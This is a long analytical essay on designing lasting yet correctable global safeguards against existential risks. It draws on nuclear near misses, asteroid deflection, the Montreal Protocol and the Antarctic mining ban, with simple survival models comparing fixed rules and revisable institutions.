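In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how safety measures can cause accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions let small faults combine in ways that nobody predicted. Tight coupling means that one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding a safety device to such a system adds another part that can fail. In 1966, a reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown after pieces of the zirconium its builders had installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

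In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to American nuclear forces. In one of his cases, from the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

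The alarm network was meant to protect the weapons from sabotage, but its links between bases made a mistake at one base dangerous at others. A worldwide safeguard would have many more such links. If it ordered every laboratory to destroy its samples, or every country to cut its communications, whenever software detected an attack, a false alarm could do as much harm as a real one.

Scott Sagan's 2004 paper on nuclear security, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, described three ways in which adding backups can reduce safety. The backups may share a flaw that makes them all fail together. People may neglect a duty because they expect someone else to do it. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. Adding guards also raises the chance that at least one is a traitor. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one is about 1% among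 ten guards and 63% among a thousand.

Defensive research against pathogens can also add to the danger, because more laboratories mean more people who can handle the agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got the anthrax through his work on defending against it.

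A fixed rule can also forbid a defence that nobody expected to need. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, a sensible measure to reduce nuclear danger, prohibits every nuclear explosion in outer space, including peaceful ones. But a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid found shortly before impact. Governments can amend the treaty or leave it on three months' notice, so the prohibition is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the treaty were unbreakable, it could lead to human extinction by preventing them from deflecting the asteroid.

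The sudden failure of a safeguard can do more harm the longer the safeguard has worked. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and hide the warming caused by greenhouse gases. If a war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the hidden warming would arrive quickly, which is known as termination shock. Little warming would follow if the system had masked only a tenth of a degree, but several degrees could cause a catastrophe. People might also have emitted more greenhouse gas because they trusted the protection.

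Engineers usually respond to brittleness by adding slack, to allow time to notice mistakes, and by using different methods in different places, so that one flaw cannot disable everything. For a global safeguard, this might mean several independent monitoring systems and a human pause before drastic action. However, pausing is risky when the danger moves fast. A week's pause would hardly matter for a treaty on warheads but could be fatal during the release of an engineered pathogen.

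### The deflection dilemma

Asteroid defence, Thorstad's example of protection that creates risk, can be used as a weapon even when it works perfectly. Carl Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro described this problem in *Nature* in 1994. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so an attacker able to steer them towards us would have many to choose from.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, Carl Sagan put the chance that an asteroid impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand. He thought it more likely that the technology for deflecting asteroids would fall into the wrong hands in that time. He illustrated the danger with the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina, whose people drained a marsh they blamed for a plague. The plague ended, but the marsh had also kept out their enemies, who later marched across the dry ground and destroyed the city.

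Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets over that period at about 1 in a million. A permanent deflection system that eliminated this risk would still increase existential risk overall if the chance of somebody using it to destroy humanity exceeded 1 in a million per century. At a capture rate of 0.5%, the chance would exceed that if more than 1 captor in 5,000 wanted to kill everyone and succeeded.

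Misuse would be difficult because moving a large asteroid onto the Earth would take great precision and probably years of pushing, during which other countries could see what was happening and push the asteroid back. A government that wanted to threaten its neighbours would find missiles cheaper and easier to aim. The present technology is also weak. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid able to threaten humanity would have at least thousands of times the mass of Dimorphos. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for the powerful, permanent system that would be needed against the largest objects.

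People can also avoid most of this risk by looking for asteroids without building anything that moves them. One Econlib reader noted that asteroid watchers wanted only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras, and would want expensive space hardware only after finding a specific threat. Telescopes are useless as weapons, and they often provide decades of warning. They might provide only a year or two for comets from the outer solar system, so some risk would remain. This approach would not work for a pathogen that anyone could release within days of its discovery, which is why Bostrom wants the means of prevention in place beforehand.

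### A safe but poorer future

Even a safeguard that avoids capture, corruption and brittle failure could leave humanity worse off than accepting the risk would have. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with a case called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1% to zero. But the world becomes more authoritarian and less culturally and morally diverse, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times.

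The paper divides the effect of any such choice into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the action, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the values of the future if humanity avoids it. If the best available future is worth 100, the lower risk under the world government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the poorer future adds 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4. Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still favour the government.

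The result would be different if the danger returned every century. Suppose the future lasts at most 100 centuries. With a 1% risk in each century, humanity can expect about 63 centuries without the world government. With the government, humanity gets all 100, which are worth 95 after the 5% reduction. Because the risk compounds, the government would be worth having unless it reduced the value of each century by more than about 37%. The case against it is strongest when it causes a permanent loss to prevent a temporary danger.

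The same calculation should include capture. In Ord's basic model, with *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 0.5%, the future is worth about 166 centuries, compared with 99 at a constant risk of 1%. A 5% loss of value would reduce the 166 to about 158, still well above 99. A loss of about 40% would cancel the benefit. This assumes that someone can measure how much worse a conformist, closely watched society is, which is a moral judgement as much as an estimate.

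Defenders of Maxipok can reply that surviving futures will not differ in value by amounts like 5%. Bostrom has suggested that many good enough civilisations would eventually move towards the best possible course, so a poor start would hardly matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this for societies under permanent control. A dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep the same aims. A safeguard that suppressed disagreement would make such moral progress less likely, so the reply is weakest for safeguards of that kind.

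The loss also continues after the danger has ended. If vaccines made the terrorists' weapons harmless after two centuries, the world government would prevent nothing but would still lower the value of every later century by 5%. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major international laws and treaties include reauthorisation clauses, so that they expire unless renewed. Such a clause would limit the loss from an outdated safeguard, but it could also let each generation mistakenly allow a necessary one to expire. The chance of that mistake would compound just as the chance of repeal does.

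## Do institutions that can correct their mistakes do better than fixed rules?

Whether a safeguard should expire unless renewed depends on how well later generations are likely to judge it. If they will fix its faults more often than they discard it by mistake, being able to revise it makes humanity safer. The best-known argument for trusting revision comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who both start from the premise that people are often wrong and rarely know what they are wrong about.

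### The case for correction

Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He complained that since Plato they had instead asked who should rule. On Popper's principle, the first version of a safeguard matters less than how easily people can find and correct its mistakes.

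Karl Popper called his method piecemeal social engineering. A reformer changes one thing, such as a tax or a type of insurance, compares the result with what they expected, and adjusts. If the change goes wrong, the harm is limited, and people can tell what caused it. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes his remark that such a reformer "knows that we can learn only from our mistakes". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted public institutions to have the critical spirit of natural science.

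Popper contrasted this with Utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Two of his objections also apply to permanent safeguards. Rulers who impose a blueprint have to silence complaints, so they stop hearing that it is failing. A blueprint also takes longer than a lifetime to carry out, and the drafters' successors may have different goals.

Popper did not oppose protection as such. In a passage quoted in the reading notes *The Open Society and Its Enemies by Karl Popper* (2023), he tells reformers to fight "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" before pursuing its greatest good, partly because more people will agree on what is evil. Extinction is an obvious candidate for such an evil.

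Deutsch extends the argument to dangers that nobody has foreseen. According to Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, he separates prediction, which reasons from present knowledge, from prophecy, which fails to allow for knowledge that people have yet to create. A permanent list of forbidden technologies would be prophecy in this sense. He also holds that people can do anything the laws of physics permit if they know how, according to sive.rs's reading notes on the book. Dealing with an unknown danger would therefore take knowledge that nobody has yet, and a society that has stopped learning can't get it.

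In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock reported finding CFCs throughout the air over the Atlantic and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later, two other chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone. If governments had halted atmospheric chemistry in 1973 as a precaution, CFCs would have stayed in refrigerators, and nobody would have known what was thinning the ozone layer.

Deutsch concludes that blocking correction is the gravest mistake of all. In a quotation collected on Quotewise, he asks whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only one, from which all others follow. In *Why It's Good to Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), he observes that almost everyone accepts in the abstract that people can be mistaken about anything, but few have ever seriously believed it. Anyone who drafts an unamendable law would have to lack that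 serious belief.

But Deutsch's imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes can support either side. Extinction would destroy those means more thoroughly than any law could, so a person who took the imperative literally might accept a severe prohibition if it were the only way to prevent extinction. Most of the danger also comes from new knowledge. Deutsch's argument shows that a safeguard must not stop people from learning, but it doesn't show that they will always learn in time to prevent a catastrophe.

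### When the first error is the last

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the standard reply that with existential risks there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time is unworkable. People have to anticipate new threats and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong. Ord makes the same point in *The Precipice*.

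Bostrom adds that communities learned to handle poisonous foods, epidemics and factory explosions because these happened many times and left survivors. He doubts that the habits, norms and institutions formed this way will suit a danger that has never occurred, and he suspects that people fear such a danger too little because they have never seen one.

Piecemeal engineering depends on mistakes being small and on people surviving to study them. These conditions hold for a tax but might both fail for a decision to let laboratories work on a pathogen that could kill everyone.

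Popper's defenders have two replies. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that banning any trial that might go wrong is itself dangerous, because it blocks new methods that would have reduced existing hazards. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that vaccines, protective equipment and drugs can reduce the threat of an engineered pandemic without a surveillance state, which could stay rich and powerful whether or not it stopped pandemics. Both replies are sound about hazards in general, but neither helps if a lethal agent escapes before the vaccine exists, and Bostrom is right about that case.

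Popper gave a better answer in later work. An animal that acts on a wrong expectation may die of it, but a person can state the expectation, criticise it and abandon it, and so correct some errors before acting on them. How much this helps depends on the evidence people can learn from.

### What can stand in for failure?

Near misses are the most obvious substitute for disasters as a source of lessons. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The United States then set up a confidential system through which crews of every airline could report such incidents.

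Institutions have learned less from nuclear near misses. In November 1979 somebody fed a training tape into the live computers of the American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The command then built a separate site for running tests, which guarded against one cause of false alarms but not others. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced two more. Secrecy also delays learning. The nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59 became widely known only in 2002, forty years after the incident.

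Suppose that one near miss in fifty would end in catastrophe, and that a century contains five near misses. The risk for that century is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The one-in-fifty figure has to be a guess, because people can count near misses but only catastrophes could reveal how many end in catastrophe. Even so, a reform that halves the number of near misses roughly halves the risk, whatever the true fraction is, provided that the remaining ones are no more dangerous than those it prevented.

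Smaller accidents give firmer evidence because something actually goes wrong. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Virologists learned, without any human deaths, that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. But the researchers soon published the work, so anyone hoping to make a deadlier smallpox could learn from it too.

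To help institutions prepare for a catastrophe, an accident also has to resemble it. When a mild germ escapes from a laboratory, investigators can learn as much about the laboratory's filters and procedures as they would if the germ were lethal, but they learn little about how hospitals or governments would cope with a lethal one.

Where there are no accidents to learn from, people must rely on theory and simulation. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would set the atmosphere alight. They could not safely test this, so they calculated that it would not, and they were right. For particle accelerators, there is evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have long produced collisions far more energetic than any in a laboratory without destroying anything. Bostrom finds this more reassuring than theory alone, though he notes that some factor other than energy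 might matter. Researchers who model nuclear winter have compared their simulations with the smoke that Canadian wildfires sent into the stratosphere in 2017.

Theory works best where the physics is well understood and nobody is trying to defeat the precautions. It was wrong about the yield of Castle Bravo, and it is much weaker against an attacker who chooses a method the defenders did not model. A correct forecast also does not guarantee action. Bostrom observes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

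### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a worldwide safeguard that governments have kept correcting. The treaty phased out CFCs and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light.

The first warning of ozone loss came in 1974, from an incomplete theory. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had expected. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while NASA was still flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. According to E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, they signed "without knowing for sure" what was causing the hole.

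The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, had weak rules when it was agreed in 1987. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, lists the requirements as a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, the gases in some fire extinguishers. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under those rules, even with the first tightening in 1990. Projections show a long-term fall only with the second tightening, in 1992. If members had been unable to amend the 1987 text, the treaty would have slowly failed even if they had all obeyed it.

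The *Montreal Protocol* can be changed in two ways. To control a new substance, governments have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a substance already listed, they can make an adjustment, which is faster. Members base adjustments on scientific assessments and must circulate any proposal six months before the meeting that will decide on it. They try for consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice, under a clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

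The members of the Montreal Protocol also corrected its voting rule. At first, an adjustment to the treaty needed a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled gases, which favoured the biggest users. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group can outvote the other.

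The list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that governments adjusted the controls at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. They also adopted five amendments between 1990 and 2016. The main changes were as follows:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 and freeze halons |
| 1990 | End the most damaging gases by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones |
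| 1992 | Bring the developed countries' date forward to 1996, and start to limit HCFCs, the milder substitutes |
| 2007 | End nearly all production of HCFCs about ten years sooner |
| 2016 | Limit HFCs, a later substitute that spares ozone but warms the climate |

The 2018 adjustment slightly widened the uses for which countries could go on making small amounts of HCFCs, but the general direction was toward tighter rules, and the effect is clear. NOAA reports that human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. If emissions had instead grown by 3% a year, harmful ultraviolet radiation at the Earth's surface would have roughly doubled by the middle of this century. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates for the ozone layer's return to its 1980 state as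 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### Errors that members have not corrected

Institutions that can revise their rules do not always do so. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting gases that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The exemption rested on an estimate from the 1990s that only 0.5% of the feedstock would leak and that its use would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues put the leakage at about 3.6% for most of these gases and found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They expect the ozone layer outside the polar regions to recover about seven years late if nothing changes.

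Correction also depends on measurement. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, when they should have been falling towards zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the discovery became public. Nobody had reported the production, so only air samples could have revealed it. The network that monitors the air is now shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members could not agree in Kigali in November 2026 on terms for new monitoring stations or on measures to strengthen the treaty's institutions.

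Without long records, people could easily take one year's ozone hole as proof that the Montreal Protocol is working or failing. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attribute the jump to unusual winds around the pole and say recovery remains on track.

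### Why ozone is an easier case

Institutions dealing with most other dangers would not have the advantages that the Montreal Protocol had. Young, in *The success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, points out that the treaty covered only a few chemicals, which had few uses and came from a small group of companies. Industry found substitutes, and richer members have paid poorer ones to adopt them. In Kigali, the members agreed on a further $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

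The damage to the ozone layer was gradual and reversible. The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 rules were too weak, but the result was a few more years of rising chlorine, which peaked in the late 1990s and has since declined. Bostrom's 2002 paper uses the thinning of the ozone layer as its example of a global risk that humanity can endure. The treaty is therefore good evidence that governments can correct a safeguard over decades if its early failures are survivable. If a single release of a pathogen could kill everyone, a first version that prevented only half of the releases would not be enough.

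### A fixed rule against a revisable body

The value of being able to revise a rule depends on how quickly the rule would otherwise go out of date and how quickly the institution in charge of it learns. The following example uses invented numbers to show this trade-off.

The fixed rule is well designed for its time, and in its first century it leaves a residual risk of 0.1%. Conditions then change around it, so the risk rises by 0.02 percentage points each century. In century *k* it is

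0.1% + 0.02% × (*k* − 1)

The revisable body is ten times worse at the start, with a risk of 1%, because its staff are inexperienced. It learns from near misses, accidents and theory, and cuts that risk by a tenth each century. But people who can improve its rules can also spoil them, and bad revisions add a constant 0.05%. Its risk in century *k* is

1% × 0.9^(*k* − 1) + 0.05%

Multiplying the survival chances for each century gives:

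| Centuries | Survival under the fixed rule | Survival under the revisable body |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 93% |
| 29 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 33% | 86% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.6% |

The body has the lower risk in each century from the thirteenth onwards, but it takes until the twenty-ninth, or 2,900 years, to make up for its higher risk in the early centuries. No institution in the historical record has lasted that long. Someone who expects the danger to pass after two centuries should choose the fixed rule, because it gives a 99.8% chance of surviving them, compared with 98% under the body.

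The table below changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Body overtakes the rule after | Survival for 100 centuries, rule | Survival for 100 centuries, body |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 centuries | 33% | 86% |
| Bad revisions add 0.5% | 59 centuries | 33% | 55% |
| Body improves by only 1% per century | 69 centuries | 33% | 50% |
| Rule worsens ten times more slowly | 79 centuries | 82% | 86% |
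| Conditions never change | 201 centuries | 90% | 86% |

The most important assumption is that conditions change. The rule gets so much worse as they do that even a body that learned nothing would overtake it after 96 centuries. If conditions never change, as might happen once invention ends, the rule stays ahead for about twenty thousand years. The records described earlier suggest that rules on dangerous technology can go out of date within decades, as New START and the American controls on microbes did.

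The dispute between Popper and Bostrom bears on how fast the body can learn. An improvement of 10% per century looks modest compared with the Montreal Protocol, whose members cut emissions by about 4% a year. But they could measure the gases directly, and nobody can measure a 1% risk of extinction per century. If the body learned almost nothing from near misses and theory, an improvement of 1% per century would be more realistic than 10%. The example also assumes that the body survives long enough to learn. If the risk in its first century were 20% instead of 1%, it would not overtake the fixed rule until the fifty-fourth century.

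The chance of a bad revision could be much higher than 0.05%. Caplan's overall estimate of the chance of a lasting world tyranny is about 0.5% per century when spread evenly, and a captured body would revise its rules to suit its captors. Even at that rate, the body does better than the fixed rule after 100 centuries. The example also favours the fixed rule by assuming that nobody captures the rule's enforcers and by leaving out the chance that the rule fails suddenly because it forbids the one defence people turn out to need.

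Over a long enough future, the constant 0.05% risk per century from bad revisions makes catastrophe almost certain under the revisable body too. Without that risk, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely under this body, because the other risks add up to a finite total. With it, the total hazard grows without limit, and the chance of survival halves about every 139,000 years. For an even chance of lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable, the risk from bad revisions could not exceed about 1 in 17 million per century. If people instead learned to revise more safely with experience, so that this risk also fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would return to 90%.

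## Can a safeguard be lasting and still be corrected?

In the example of the fixed rule and the revisable body, the rule becomes dangerous because nobody can change it, and bad changes eventually ruin the body. Designers might avoid both problems by fixing one part of a safeguard and leaving the rest open. Every such design needs a procedure for correcting the safeguard. The amendment-channel problem is that people can use the same procedure to repeal the safeguard or turn it to other ends.

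Antarctica provides the best real example of a lasting safeguard that can still be corrected. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peace and science. In 1991 its members added the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that bans mining and took effect in 1998. Some parts of the protocol are much harder to change than others.

### Fixing the duty and leaving the means open

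One design makes a short statement of duty hard to change and puts the methods in documents that are easier to change. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources "other than scientific research". Separate annexes cover waste, wildlife, pollution from ships and other matters. Until 2048, all the consultative parties, the 29 countries that make decisions under the treaty, would have to agree to lift the mining ban. A change to the wildlife annex normally takes effect a year after governments adopt it, unless one of those countries objects or asks for more time.

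The Antarctic mining ban is in the protocol's main text, so governments can't lift it by editing an annex. But they can neglect a duty without repealing it. The protocol committed them to write rules on who pays for environmental damage, and they adopted those rules in 2005. Twenty years later the rules were still not in force because nine countries, including the United States, China and Japan, had not approved them, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025).

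The need for consensus also prevents governments from strengthening the protection. The conservation charity WWF reports in *Antarctic Treaty is failing to keep up* that delegates at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima agreed that emperor penguins needed protecting, but a few governments blocked special status for the species. The same proposal had failed in 2024 and 2025, according to ICAS, a research institute.

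A possible remedy is to make safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen, as the Montreal Protocol does by letting a two-thirds majority tighten its limits. But tightening can be a mistake if it forbids a defence that people turn out to need. The Antarctic wildlife annex deals with this by making an exception for emergencies that threaten human life, provided that governments immediately report what they did.

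### Choosing who may change the rules

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. If AI systems ran it, they would store both the current rule and a description of a valid vote. They would ignore bribes, forged instructions and orders from a general, but adopt a new rule after a valid vote. The paper notes that this kind of stability might require some of the same techniques as locking in a particular set of values.

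Anyone who wanted to capture such an institution would attack the vote. They might restrict who can vote, control what voters hear or, if digital minds had votes, copy their digital supporters. The definition of a valid vote therefore has to be at least as hard to change as the safeguard. Voters must also be unable to abolish voting, or one bad majority could permanently prevent correction. That prohibition is a fixed rule, but it concerns procedure and leaves the safeguard's content open to change.

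Germany's constitution of 1949 comes close to this design. It forbids amendments that would abandon human dignity or the basic principle of democracy. But its last article allows the German people to replace the document with a constitution they freely adopt. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the protected principles.

A delay before repeal can help prevent decisions made in panic. In Norway, parliament cannot pass a proposed constitutional amendment until voters have elected a new parliament. Suppose each vote has a 1% chance of approving a mistaken repeal. If repeal needs two votes and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. If the panic or propaganda behind the first mistake lasts long enough to cause a second one half the time, the chance is about 1 in 200. But a delayed repeal may come too late if the existing rule forbids the only defence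 against a pathogen that is already spreading.

### Making protection firmer in stages

People could also begin with a safeguard that is easy to correct and make it more stable as they learn. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, this would let the founders spread the cost, wait for better technology, and put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. They might first make an institution stable enough to last a few decades, then a few hundred years, while they reflected on its aims.

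Governments changed course before they banned mining in Antarctica. They agreed a moratorium in 1977, then in 1988 adopted a convention that would have regulated mining, assuming it might be compatible with protecting the environment. According to the Australian government's *The Madrid Protocol*, Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a ban. If governments had made the 1988 convention permanent, Antarctica would now have a system for approving mines instead of a ban.

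In a 2022 paper for the German research institute GIGA, Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings propose a further stage, in which governments would promise never to extract Antarctic oil and gas while other minerals stay under the present ban. The 1991 negotiators were concerned mainly with harm to the Antarctic environment, but burning the oil and gas would worsen climate change everywhere. Flamm and Hemmings also argue that giving up something nobody has started is easier than stopping it later. Their proposal would make permanent only the part of the ban that now has stronger reasons behind it.

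Staging leaves protection weakest at the beginning, when someone could seize the institution and use each stage to secure the next. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government doing this. A partial defence is to require rivals' consent at every stage, as in Antarctica, where no single government could make the rules permanent on its own terms. But this requirement can stall progress. The GIGA paper describes the annual treaty meetings as possibly "hollowed out", with diplomats unable to resolve the main political disputes.

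### Review without expiry

A safeguard can be reviewed regularly and stay in force if a review fails. The Madrid Protocol's ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, but from 14 January 2048 any consultative party can call a conference to review the protocol. A proposal to lift the ban must include a binding system for deciding what mining would be acceptable. If the conference reaches no agreement, the ban continues.

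This default matters because reviews often end in deadlock. Suppose a safeguard is reviewed every fifty years, and each review has a 5% chance of deadlock. If deadlock ends the safeguard, it has about a 1 in 28,500 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If deadlock leaves the safeguard in place, and each review has a 0.1% chance of wrongly replacing it, its chance of lasting that long is about 82%. But the same default would keep a harmful rule in force for as long as the parties disagreed about how to replace it.

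The United States refused to accept a permanent ban on Antarctic mining. Its chief negotiator, Curtis Bohlen, thought it wrong in principle to take the decision away from future generations, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024). The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground* quotes him as saying of the text, "It is not a permanent ban". Carlos Blasco, who chaired the Madrid meeting, called the ban "virtually impossible to reverse" even after fifty years, in the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991).

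Both descriptions fit the text because the United States secured a withdrawal clause. A review conference can adopt an amendment by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, or at least 20 of them. The amendment takes effect only if three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26. Any one of the 26 can therefore block it, but if it has not taken effect within three years, any country may withdraw from the protocol, effective two years later.

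Suppose each of the 26 independently has a 70% chance of wanting to lift the ban. Leaving aside the other members' votes, the chance that all 26 agree is about 1 in 11,000, but the chance that at least 20 do is about 30%. Opening the exit is therefore much easier than completing the amendment. The countries' decisions would not be independent, since a high oil price would tempt many of them at once. This would make both outcomes more likely than these figures suggest.

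A fixed review date can also weaken a safeguard in advance by encouraging people to prepare for its end. Flamm and Hemmings say that the prospect of 2048 is already influencing how states plan. To counter this, all the consultative parties supported a resolution at Helsinki in 2023 stating that the ban does not expire in 2048 or any other year.

### Dividing enforcement

Several bodies could share enforcement, inspect one another and rebuild any that failed. If three bodies each have a 10% chance of failing per century and nobody rebuilds them, there is a 28% chance that all three will have failed within a thousand years. If the others rebuild a failed body within ten years, the chance that all three fail together over the same thousand years is about 1 in 8,700. As with space settlements, though, rebuilding does not protect against something that destroys all three at once.

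The power to rebuild a body can also be used to capture it. Two captured bodies could declare the third corrupt and replace its staff with their own supporters. If each body has an independent 10% chance of capture per century, the chance that at least two are captured is 2.8%. That is lower than the 10% chance for a single body, but much higher than the 0.1% chance that all three are captured. To guard against this, people outside the three bodies could appoint the new staff, working from public copies of the founding rules and records.

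The Antarctic Treaty has the checking half of this design. Any consultative party can send observers to another's stations at any time, and no administrative body oversees how governments carry out the treaty, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*. Seizing the treaty's technical secretariat in Buenos Aires would therefore not give anyone control of enforcement. But if a government abandons its national inspection programme, no central body can rebuild it. Outsiders also need to see what the governments are doing. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that the treaty's secretive meeting minutes came out in record time in June 2026, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pressed for openness.

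The designs deliver different senses of permanence:

| Design | What is permanent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duty, open means | A fixed rule for the duty, and a lasting function | Governments keep providing the means |
| Endorsed sources of change | A fixed rule about who may change the safeguard | Nobody captures the vote |
| Stages | A lasting function, and perhaps a fixed rule at the end | Nobody uses an early stage to entrench their own power |
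| Review without expiry | A lasting function | Too few members want to leave |
| Divided enforcement | A lasting function | The bodies do not fail together |

None of these safeguards guarantees a lasting outcome. An institution can carry out its duty faithfully and still face a danger it cannot stop.

### What is worth making permanent?

Formation Research, a young nonprofit that studies lock-in, suggests that the few features worth locking in are those that reduce the risk of a bad lock-in. Its examples are efforts to prevent extinction and preserve competition, and a rule that nobody may ever ban criticism. It admits that later generations might condemn whatever we locked in, just as we would condemn a past society that had made slavery permanent. It says the idea is delicate and needs more work.

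*AGI and Lock-in* offers an argument that supports the proposal. A fixed yearly chance of entering some stable state compounds just as the chance of capture does, so a society that ruled nothing out would eventually lose its openness. To stay open, it would have to make the bad stable states permanently unlikely, which is a modest form of lock-in.

Preventing extinction is the easiest of the three examples to defend, because people have to survive to correct anything. Protecting criticism lets people point out that a safeguard is failing. But a criticism of the rules on pathogens might include instructions for making one, so the protection would need an exception, which a censor could stretch. Competition is the most doubtful example. Competition between companies may prevent a monopoly, but competition between states puts cautious states at a disadvantage and helped to end several arms-control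 treaties. Anyone who wanted to protect competition permanently would have to specify which kind.

### Who finds the error in the duty?

If officials may reinterpret an entrenched duty, its protection can disappear even though its words stay the same. But people cannot correct a mistaken duty if nobody may reinterpret or amend it.

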